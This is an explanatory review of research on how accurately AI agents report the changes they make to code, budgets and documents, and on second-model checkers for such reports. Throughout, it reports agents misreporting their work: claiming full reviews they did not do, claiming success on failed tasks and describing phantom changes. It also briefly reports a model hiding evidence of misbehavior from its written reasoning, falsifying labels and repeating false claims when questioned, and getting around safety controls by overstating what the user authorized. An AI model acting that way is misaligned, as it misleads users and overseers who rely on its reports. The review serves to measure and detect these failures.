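There appear to be no public DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the study, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so newer models probably do less damage, but we can only guess how much less.

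### Misreports of completed work

Accidental edits go unreported because the model lacks the information. Agents also misreport work when the information is right in front of them.

In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, every set of files fitted within the model's context, and the agent's own tool calls showed which files it had opened. The agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review (52.8%) or failed to mention the gap (27.5%). The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a file as read based on a single distinctive line from it.

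The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

The researchers made these tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The tasks also involved reviewing rather than editing, so the rates don't apply to change descriptions. The more general finding, that an accurate record in the model's context doesn't guarantee an accurate report, does apply.

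Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the work was done. A report that discloses a gap could then score lower than one that omits it. They did not test this explanation, though they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

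Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, which do the work and report back. The main agent may then have only the subagent's report of what happened. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as Smyth and colleagues point out. When they required six models to use subagents, the agents opened more of the files, but in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, they still did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

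#### What the developers report

AI companies now test for this and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's behavior and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a coding test that counts misleading statements in a model's final response, including false claims that it completed or verified something. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements at four times Astra's rate. In a simpler test, each model received a task that called for a search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra.

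Those ratios show an improvement, but not the rate a user should expect. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest answers, and ran them without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products.

Anthropic's models seem to be improving as well. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 summarized code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65.2% suggests that the test used difficult cases rather than ordinary work.

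OpenAI treats "overclaiming success" as usually a low-severity problem, unlike acts such as deleting a user's cloud data without approval. That is reasonable for comparing risks across a whole model, but a false claim, such as having checked the totals, can cause serious problems for the person who relies on it.

### Should a model write the description at all?

Some programmers would rather models didn't describe their own changes. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Kenton Varda, who in July 2026 banned AI-written change descriptions from his team. The ban covers pull requests, commit messages (the short notes programmers save with each set of changes) and issue tickets. Varda found the descriptions "worse than useless" for reviewing code. They went through details he could easily see in the code and left out the broader explanation he needed to understand what the code was doing.

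Varda complained that the descriptions wasted reviewers' time, not that they were false. A description can have full support and coverage and still have this problem. One would expect it from a model that restates a diff, although an agent with access to its own plan can also produce a dull list of edits.

The complaint depends partly on the reader. Varda can read code, so he learns nothing from a sentence that repeats it, but a budget holder who can't read formulas may learn a good deal from "a fixed number has replaced the formula for the total". In November, Willison suggested putting such descriptions behind a heading that readers can click to expand, which is milder than a ban.

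Daniel Doubrovkine, who maintains a free software library that lets Ruby programs work with Slack, the workplace messaging service, took the opposite approach in August 2026. When Slack changes the commands it offers to other programs, a scheduled workflow regenerates the matching parts of the library and opens a pull request. The message used to be something like "Update API (2026-08-11)", so the reviewer couldn't tell from it what had changed.

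The new workflow works like this:

1. A conventional program computes the diff, along with a list of the changed files and the number of lines changed in each.
2. The workflow gives the model that list and the first 20,000 bytes of the diff.
3. The model writes one short line for each group of related changes, concentrating on those that other programmers would notice, such as a new or renamed command.
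4. The workflow publishes those lines in the commit message, the pull request and the changelog, which is the library's public list of changes.

This is a good use of a model, because one change by Slack can affect dozens of generated files and the model can describe the result in a single line. Omitting the purpose of the edits also matters little here, since the reason is always that Slack changed its commands. No agent planned these edits, so there were no decisions to explain.

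The description can still be incomplete even when the diff is computed first. For a large update, 20,000 bytes covers only the first few hundred lines. Git, the version-control program that produces the diff, lists files in order of their names, so the last files are cut off. The model still sees those files in the list, but not what changed inside them. Git's plain diff command also leaves out new files until someone registers them, so unless another step does that, the model could miss a command in a new file.

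The workflow falls back on the old generic message if the model's answer is empty or in the wrong format, but it doesn't check whether the answer is true. A well-formatted line about a command that doesn't exist would go into the pull request, and a reviewer would have to catch it.

### Reasons and rejected alternatives

Most of what Varda wanted from a description is not in the diff. When an agent made the decisions, the rest has to come from the agent's own record, which can include the purpose of a change, the information that prompted it, and the options the agent considered and rejected.

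In the budget, the total changed from a formula to a fixed number. The agent may have tried to keep the formula, gotten an error, and pasted in the result as a temporary fix, or it may have concluded that the user wanted the total frozen. The change record is identical in both cases, but the user should repair the cell in the first and may only need to correct a misunderstanding in the second. The agent's reason matters for Brook Bakery too. If the agent wrote "I assumed that Brook Bakery was an old name for Brook Catering", the user could correct the assumption at once.

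Rejected alternatives don't appear in either copy. For example, an agent might have considered rounding the new rate of 37.80 up to 38 and decided against it. Most users won't care, and a report that listed every discarded idea would be tiresome. But if the request had two reasonable readings and the agent picked one, the user needs to know about the other.

The difficulty is that a stated reason is much harder to check than a change. One explanation can contain several claims, and each needs different evidence:

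| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| "The first catering rate is now 42.00." | The after-state |
| "The caterer's new price list gives 42.00." | The price list |
| "I read the price list before changing the rate." | The transcript of tool calls |
| "I changed the rate because of the price list." | Nothing conclusive |

The transcript could show that the agent opened the price list and then changed the rate. That would make the explanation plausible, but the agent might still have taken the 5% from the request and mentioned the price list because it happened to match. Other research that Smyth and colleagues cite has found that models' explanations of their answers can leave out what led to those answers.

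Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can help readers check the final report, especially when the two contradict each other, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include evidence of its own misbehavior there. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards isn't a reliable check either. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, had it label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but when questioned afterwards it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

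Claims about permission are easier to check, because the user knows what they asked for. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. If a model writes "I raised marquee hire by 5% as you requested" and the budget holder made no such request, they can check their original request and see that the stated reason is false, even though the change is real.

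## How often are model-written descriptions wrong or incomplete?

Published error rates range from under 2% to over 90%. Most of this research covers code, because public repositories contain huge numbers of changes with descriptions. Little of it covers the budgets, contracts and membership lists that people give to agents at work.

### Documents

In the most direct test on documents, which is also one of the oldest, Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to summarize the revisions to 42 scientific papers. For each paper, they gave the model a complete list of the changed sentences, 33 on average. Each sentence came with its section title and labels for the edit's type, such as an addition, and purpose, such as correcting grammar. The model therefore did not have to find any changes or guess the reasons for them.

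Even so, GPT-4 covered only 79% of edits, against 99% for people, and missed about seven in an average paper. Length explains little of the gap, since GPT-4's descriptions averaged 309 words and people's averaged 346. GPT-4 described more edits per sentence (2.4 against 1.7), and more of its sentences were too vague to match to particular edits. People went through each paper section by section, whereas GPT-4 usually grouped edits by type. Working in order may make it easier to notice a skipped edit, though the study did not test this.

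The researchers tested one 2023 model with one kind of prompt, and today's models would probably omit less from a list of 33 edits. The 99% coverage for people is also a high standard, because those people were trained annotators who had to link each sentence to the edits it described.

People writing in a hurry do much worse than those annotators. Wikipedia editors can attach a short note, called an edit summary, to each change. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 35% of 100 randomly chosen summaries were misleading, usually because they were vague or mentioned only part of the edit. The figure is approximate because the two judges sometimes disagreed; 23% of the summaries were marked as misleading by both judges, and 46% by at least one.

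The researchers then had GPT-4 write summaries from the diffs. For 99 edits, three master's students compared GPT-4's summaries with the editors' own and with those of two small models. They picked GPT-4's summary as the best more often than any other, and as the worst less often. One of the small models, trained on summaries by GPT-3.5, did about as well as the editors.

A summary can win such a comparison and still be wrong, so the researchers also checked 150 summaries for errors. GPT-4 described the change correctly in 92% of its summaries that the students had picked as best, but in only 40% of those they hadn't picked as best or worst. In that second group, another 32% left out part of the edit, and the researchers classed 24% as unrelated to it. They chose the 150 to cover every outcome of the comparison, so these figures don't give an overall error rate.

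The judges in *Edisum* thought a model given only the diff could describe what changed for at least 96% of edits, but could explain why for only 8–28%.

### Tables and databases

*Multi-Dimensional Summarization Agents with Context-Aware Reasoning over Enterprise Tables* (2025) compares three ways of summarizing changes in business data:

| Method | Faithful to the data | Significant changes covered |
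|---|---|---|
| A model with a simple prompt | 43% | 0% |
| Fixed templates | 69% | 20% |
| Computed differences, then a model | 83% | 60% |

This supports computing the differences first, but the third method also splits the work among several agents and gives the model structured figures, so some of the gain may come from those. The 69% for templates is also odd, because templates filled from correct data should rarely produce a false sentence. The measure may also penalize other faults. Even the best method left out 40% of the significant changes.

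For databases, the main evidence comes from agents that did damage. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents tasks with hidden hazards. In one, they asked the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out a backup copy of the orders. Each agent had up to 15 turns, in which it could run database commands, list the database's contents and file a report. The researchers knew the real state of the database, so they could compare each report with the damage.

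Kaya and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. Of the reports agents wrote, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the automatic scoring also passed some misleading reports.

The models were small, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so we can infer little about leading models from the 4%. But any agent with a turn limit can run out of turns, however well it writes, and leave the user with no description. A program could still compute a diff from the saved copies.

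An agent can also report changing a record when it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the system in simulated customer-service and app tasks. In some customer-service settings, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the tasks they had failed, compared with 3% in a telecom setting. Among coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own app tasks, false success reached 75.8%.

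The customer-service percentages are shares of failed tasks, so the risk across all tasks is lower. For example, an agent that fails 10% of its tasks and claims success in half of those failures would mislead its user in 5% of all tasks.

### Pull requests and commit messages

A pull request (code changes submitted for review) has a description at the top and contains one or more commits, which are smaller saved steps with their own short messages.

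Gong and colleagues scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests with a formula:

Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

- Scope measures whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed.
- File types measures whether the agent really changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests.
- Task type measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug.

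A score below 0.61 counted as seriously inconsistent. Suppose a description fits perfectly except that it mentions tests and the agent changed no test files. If the file-type part scores 0, the total is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, just below the cutoff.

The formula flagged 1.7% of the pull requests. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The Claude Code figure is based on only two flagged pull requests out of 220.

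To test the formula, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that really were misaligned, was 0.742. *Recall*, the share of misaligned cases that the formula flagged, was 0.548. For every 100 misaligned descriptions, the formula would flag about 55 and miss 45, and it would wrongly flag about 19 others.

If those two figures held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 1.7% × 0.742 ÷ 0.548, or 2.3%. This correction is rough because the labeled sample deliberately included a spread of scores, agents and task types.

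The 1.7% is better understood as the share of descriptions with a mismatch obvious enough for a crude check to find. Even a corrected figure would leave out some errors, because the researchers counted partly misaligned descriptions as aligned and the formula doesn't check whether individual statements are true. If an agent wrote that it had set a time limit to 30 seconds when it had set it to 300, the length, file types and wording could all be fine.

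The researchers classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type of error. Phantom changes made up 45.4%, understated scope 22.0%, and placeholder or incomplete text 18.8%. Phantom changes accounted for 74% of the Copilot cases, while understated scope was the most common problem for Cursor and Devin.

Some of the phantom changes probably came from agents that announced their work and then stopped before finishing. The advice to reviewers includes checking that the diff isn't empty and watching for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which such an agent would leave in its description.

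Programmers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. A misleading description may lead them to reject a pull request, but they would also reject one with no finished work in it, whatever the description claimed. Flagged pull requests were still accepted less often after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Those adjustments can't fully separate the effect of a bad description from that of unfinished work, so the result doesn't show that better descriptions would get more code accepted.

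#### Hallucinations in commit messages

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, read individual messages instead of scoring them with a formula. They gave code diffs to three small models trained for the task and judged 268 commit messages from each:

| Model | Hallucination | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.2% | 15.3% |
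| CCT5, 220 million parameters | 19.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.6% | 16.4% |

A hallucination here is a message that conflicts with the code change, contradicts itself, merely copies the input or doesn't do what a commit message should. Conflict with the code was by far the most common type. In one example, the change added support for protocol versions below 3, but the message described a fix for version 3.

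The "unsure" cases needed knowledge of the project to settle. If all of them were hallucinations, the rates would be 25–38%. The study checked whether the change supported what each message said, not whether the message was complete, so a true message that left out half the change could still pass. The researchers tested only small models and left out commercial ones because of the cost.

The same study tested 26 automatic measures for spotting hallucinations. Some compare the message with the code or with a human-written message. Others measure how confident a model was in each word or how much the changed lines of code influenced what it wrote.

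The researchers scored each measure by the chance that it would rank a random hallucinated message as more suspicious than a random sound one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The best single measure for commit messages scored 0.62, and a combination of measures scored 0.75. Adding comparisons with human-written messages barely improved the combination, which helps because a new change has no human-written message to compare against.

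A score of 0.75 might help a reviewer decide which messages to read first, but it is far too low for approving messages automatically. The combined detector was right about 79% of the time. A program that approved every message would have been right almost as often, because more than three-quarters of the messages were sound.

### Are agents' descriptions better than people's?

Two studies from January 2026 use text similarity to compare agents with human programmers. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) starts with 33,596 agent-written and 6,618 human-written pull requests, and measures similarity in samples of 647 and 571. It uses embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score near 1 means two texts are very alike.

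| Comparison | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message and code change | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pull request description and commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits better, while people summarize whole pull requests better. That is plausible, but the differences are small and neither row compares the text with the code directly. The first row compares each real commit message with one that another model wrote from the code change, and that reference message could itself be wrong. In the second row, an agent would score higher if it reported the same phantom change in both the commit message and the description. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

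*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 agent-written and 5,081 human-written pull requests from the same collection. Agents' descriptions matched the diffs slightly better than people's on every measure. But a measure based on shared words gave typical scores of 0.09 for agents and 0.07 for people, which makes the descriptions look almost unrelated to the code, while an embedding model gave 0.94 and 0.93, which makes them look almost perfect. The study included only pull requests that programmers had accepted, which leaves out many of the worst descriptions.

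Text similarity mostly shows that a description is about the right subject. It is weak evidence of accuracy because a small difference in wording can reverse the meaning. "Marquee hire rose from 500 to 525" and "Marquee hire fell from 525 to 500" share nearly all their words, but only one describes the budget change correctly.

Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model as a detector. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in the hand-labeled sample only 8% of its flags were right. Similarity was also an unreliable sign of accuracy in the commit-message study, where CCT5's messages were the closest to the human-written ones but CCT5 hallucinated more often than Qwen2.5.

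### Reports on a whole job

An agent's report at the end of a job usually covers more than a commit message does and can be wrong in more ways. Of the 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The agents wrote these reports from their own sessions, and the researchers checked each claim against the conversation and the tool-call record.

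Many such claims are about more than what changed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the task's success. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it.

Other claims misstated the changes themselves. One agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program, but in one of them it had only added supporting code, so part of the claim was a phantom change. Another correctly reported creating four new to-do files but gave the new total as 14 instead of ten. A user noticed each of these errors, so they may not represent the ones that nobody caught.

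Incomplete reports are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete report would contain. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the full records of 37 coding jobs to write questions about them, then had a language model answer the questions. It answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7% from the full records. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of what was missing.

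In one job, the agent found that some users might see a server error after changing their password on another device, but it didn't explain this in its reports. In another, the agent mentioned a test in its report but didn't identify the two test scripts or describe what each did.

When human annotators examined a sample of the missing facts, they found that the reports mentioned 55–59% without enough detail to answer the question and didn't mention 34–42% at all. Adding a bare mention made no detectable difference to the score, while adding evidence from the record raised it by about 19 points. A report can therefore have a high coverage score and still lack a lot of information.

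Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found the lowest figure for completeness. Across 5,115 coding sessions, the final report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. But the actions included reading files and running searches, which few users would want listed, so an agent could leave out more than 90% of its actions and still report every change.

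The study also found some evidence that agents describe their plans instead of their work. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report tended to resemble the plan, although reports did not generally resemble the plan more closely than they resembled the agent's actions.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

The main results are hard to compare because almost every one counts a different thing:

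| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request | A low score on the formula | 1.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Commit message | A hallucination | 14–22% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Edit | The summary doesn't mention it | 21% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work report | At least one unfaithful claim | 37% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Action | The report doesn't refer to it | 91% |

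Even within a single study, the error rate depends on whether claims or whole reports are counted. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for an automatic checker imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in their test were unfaithful. That is roughly one claim in five, compared with more than one report in three.

Longer descriptions have more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n sentences is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% for six sentences and 64% for 20. In practice, errors seem to cluster, with some reports probably bad throughout and most fine. The work reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if a fifth of the claims had gone wrong independently, around 70% of the reports would have had an error instead of 37%.

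Longer jobs also produce more facts that a report can leave out. Xu and colleagues checked each coding job at four points, and the average number of facts missing from the reports rose from about 9 at the first point to 22 at the last.

The models differ as well. GPT-4 and the small models that wrote the commit messages are much less capable than current models, and the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The work reports are more recent, but they come from the same collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about agents in general. Nobody appears to have run the same test of change descriptions on a series of models from 2023 to now, and we would need that to measure how fast they are improving.

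### Does the evidence from code apply to office work?

The same kinds of error probably occur in reports on contract changes. The most common subtype that Yang and colleagues found was a claim that the work was complete when part of it was missing. An agent that writes "I raised all catering rates" after missing one has made the same mistake. Placeholder text, understated scope and phantom changes could also appear.

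The rates are much less likely to carry over. The pull-request formula relies heavily on which types of file changed, but an agent working on a budget may change only one file, and the formula would not flag a phantom note in that file. Programmers also expect commit messages to be brief and have the diff beside them, so they may accept omissions that would mislead a budget holder. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, most models handled Python almost without loss but damaged many other kinds of document, so agents may also make more accidental changes in office documents that a description could miss.

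*WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, found that even an edit aimed at one object could alter others. Common failures included changed text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and structural changes to parts the agent should have left alone. A diff that compares only the words would miss the formatting changes.

An organization can measure how often descriptions of changes to its own documents are wrong or incomplete. It could save the before-state and after-state for 100 typical jobs, compute the diffs, and have someone count how many of each description's claims the diff supports and how many of the changes the description mentions. The sample would need to include long and complicated jobs as well as easy ones. Even if all 100 descriptions were free of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

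## Can a second model catch the errors?

Few users will check an agent's report line by line, so a product might have a second model compare the description with the diff or the two saved copies and flag any errors. This method is much better suited to catching false statements than omissions, because the model can take each sentence and look for the change it describes, but to catch an omission it has to think of a change that no sentence mentions.

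In the event budget, the claim in S3 is that the agent added a note dating the new rates. The checker can test this by looking for the note. But the report doesn't mention that a fixed number replaced the formula for the total (record c7), so it gives the checker no reason to examine the total.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this gap with lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists, removed two right words from others, and asked models to correct them. Two fairly small models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 38%, but it also added more than five unsupported words to the average list that was already correct. (Some of those may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.)

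Part of the problem is logical and would affect any reviewer, including a person. Suppose a reviewer could judge perfectly whether any given word belongs on the list. They could remove every wrong word by checking the entries one at a time. But they couldn't be sure the list was complete without outside information, such as the number of words it should contain. For changes to a file, a computed diff provides that information.

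### Spotting what is missing from a text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of the task. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for an exact list of the missing items. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from pull requests, and the two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

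The score, called F1, combines the share of missing items that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 100. These are the two best results and two from well-known OpenAI models:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
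| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

No model scored above 40 on pull requests.

The researchers also had three models look for inserted lines. All three scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on pull requests. When the same models looked for missing lines, they scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on pull requests. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in code even without the original beside it. A phantom change in a budget report would stand out much less.

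Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on different parts of its input as it writes. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no position in the edited copy for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on pull requests rose from 35.7 to 64.9.

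The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look, which would help any reader. Markers aren't much of a remedy, since whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

There appear to be no published AbsenceBench scores for 2026 models, which may do far better. Even so, there is little reason to use a model for these tasks. As Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program can solve all of them, because the missing text is in one copy and not in the other. Checking a change description is harder, because the checker must decide whether the description conveys a change that it may express in completely different words.

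### Omissions in clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on that harder task comes from medicine. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in these notes. The usual automatic check is a second model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test these checkers. Each pair has a correct note and a copy with one planted error. The copy omits a fact that the transcript establishes in 298 pairs, and adds or alters content in the other 202.

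They tried eight designs, which cover every combination of three choices:

- The checker looks only for unsupported statements, or also for anything important that is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure was *paired discrimination*, the chance that a checker scores the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

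Even these figures overstate how well a checker would do in real use, where it has no correct version of the note to compare against. When the checker saw one note at a time, the design with the best paired scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones. Another design, which gave yes-or-no answers, flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions but also 32.1% of the correct ones. Telling a checker to look for omissions seems mainly to have made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing.

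#### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another step removes weak entries and grades the rest by clinical importance.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

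The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt, which an automatic optimizer wrote, tells the model to list and check the facts in one step. Once the researchers gave the model enough room to reason, the prompt caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for.

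Both methods still missed most of the omissions, but the improvement is large. The researchers traced its source on a smaller set of notes, where an ordinary checker scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised the score to 0.634, and a pipeline that also asked for a separate answer on each fact scored 0.786. The list accounted for about a third of the gain and the separate answers for the rest. Letting the ordinary checker reason at length, without a list, raised its score to 0.670.

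How the pipeline combines the answers also matters. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average, so correct notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions averaged 92.9%. A cutoff based on coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers, with the same rate of false alarms. A change description could likewise have high coverage but omit a critical change.

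Checking whether each fact appears in a note does little to catch false statements, because an invented finding doesn't remove any of the real ones. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, worse than all eight simple designs. To catch both omissions and false statements, a product therefore needs to check that the facts appear in the text and that the facts support the text.

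The test used planted errors, which are tidier than real ones. When the researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the prompt. The lead author works at Composo, which runs checkers of this kind, although the study's results are mostly unfavorable to them. Results also depended on the model. With a Gemini model, one of the simple designs caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was still much better at detecting added or altered content.

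### Checking descriptions against code changes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, ran a test much closer to change reports. They had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce seven types of error into real commit messages. Six openly available models then judged whether each message matched its diff. The final set had 32,160 sound messages and 19,967 faulty ones.

The table shows the share of faulty messages that the two best models caught, along with the average for all six:

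| Error in the message | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-20B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented change | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Omitted change | 85% | 81% | 64% |
| Wrong file | 91% | 90% | 73% |
| Wrong component | 92% | 88% | 69% |
| Wrong function name | 82% | 83% | 61% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 47% |

The paper's summary gives an average detection rate of 86%, but the results by type work out to about 64%. The researchers seem to have swapped the detection rate with the share of sound messages that the models correctly approved.

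The best models caught far more omissions here than the two clinical methods, which caught 24.6% and 36.9% of those in the planted notes, though the models also raised more false alarms. They probably caught more partly because the task was smaller. The average message had 85 characters and the average diff 36 lines, and everything in the diff was a change, whereas a medical transcript mixes important facts with small talk.

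The omissions may also have been unusually obvious. Claude generated 461 of them, and the researchers kept only the 176 where Claude judged that the message clearly differed in meaning from one based on the diff. This would tend to remove subtle omissions. Even so, the three strongest models caught omitted changes less often than invented ones, by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Errors about purpose were the hardest to catch, probably because the reason for a change often isn't in the diff. In one example, a programmer had removed a debugging line to fix a bug. The altered message said the removal improved monitoring, and gpt-oss-20B accepted this under all four prompts the researchers tried.

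*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on code review comments, which are suggestions and warnings about a change. The best setup used Gemini 3 and reached an F1 of 0.85 out of 1 on 143 AI-written comments from the software company Atlassian. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the prompt. The simplest prompt cost less than a cent per comment, so a company could afford to run it on every comment.

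HalluJudge checks only for claims that the diff doesn't support, as did the detectors that Liu and colleagues tried on commit messages. A comment that praises the code's layout but doesn't mention a serious bug could pass.

### Using the diff as the list of facts

None of these studies tested a checker on reports about budgets or contracts, so what follows is an inference. The clinical pipeline had to extract its list of facts from a conversation, and building and auditing that list accounted for 90% of its cost. For changes to a file, a diff program produces the list directly and can prove that it is complete for the features it compared. The checker can then take one change record at a time instead of having to answer "is anything missing?" For c6, it would check whether any sentence mentions that marquee hire rose from 500 to 525.

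Such questions are much easier than the open one, because each gives the checker something specific to search for in a four-sentence report. The question about c7, the lost formula, needs careful wording. S4 reads "I checked the totals", and a careless checker might count that as a mention of the total. The question therefore has to be about the change, not just the cell.

In a related case, the clinical pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes that had lost their main statement of a fact but repeated the fact under another heading. Those notes were arguably still adequate, but a user won't learn from a budget report that names only the total that the total's formula is gone.

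The diff also helps with phantom changes. If a program has compared everything that could hold a note and found no new one, S3 is false, but models can fail to draw that conclusion. In *ClosureBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from incomplete records, models tended to answer "unknown" instead of the correct answer, "false", when an item was absent from a record they had been told was complete.

Sometimes "unknown" is correct, though, because the note could be in a cell comment that the program didn't compare.

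Long diffs bring back the problem of false alarms. If a checker wrongly reports an omission for 1% of records, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect description of 100 changes still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when they widened their rule to include less important facts, which caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the correct ones. Asking the checker about groups of changes, such as a 5% rise across a whole column, would reduce the number of questions.

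### What still needs judgment

Even with a perfect list, a checker has to decide whether vague wording covers a record. Suppose the agent had written "I tidied up the supplier details". The coverage rule would probably count this as a mention of c4 and c5, but a user without the diff would not suspect that one firm had replaced another. A stricter checker could reasonably report an omission.

A middle category doesn't necessarily help. Fox and colleagues originally designed part of their pipeline around three answers (fully present, partly present and absent), but the pattern they hoped to use didn't hold in new notes. A narrower question may work better, such as whether the user could learn the new value from the sentence. S1 would pass that test for anyone who knows the old rates.

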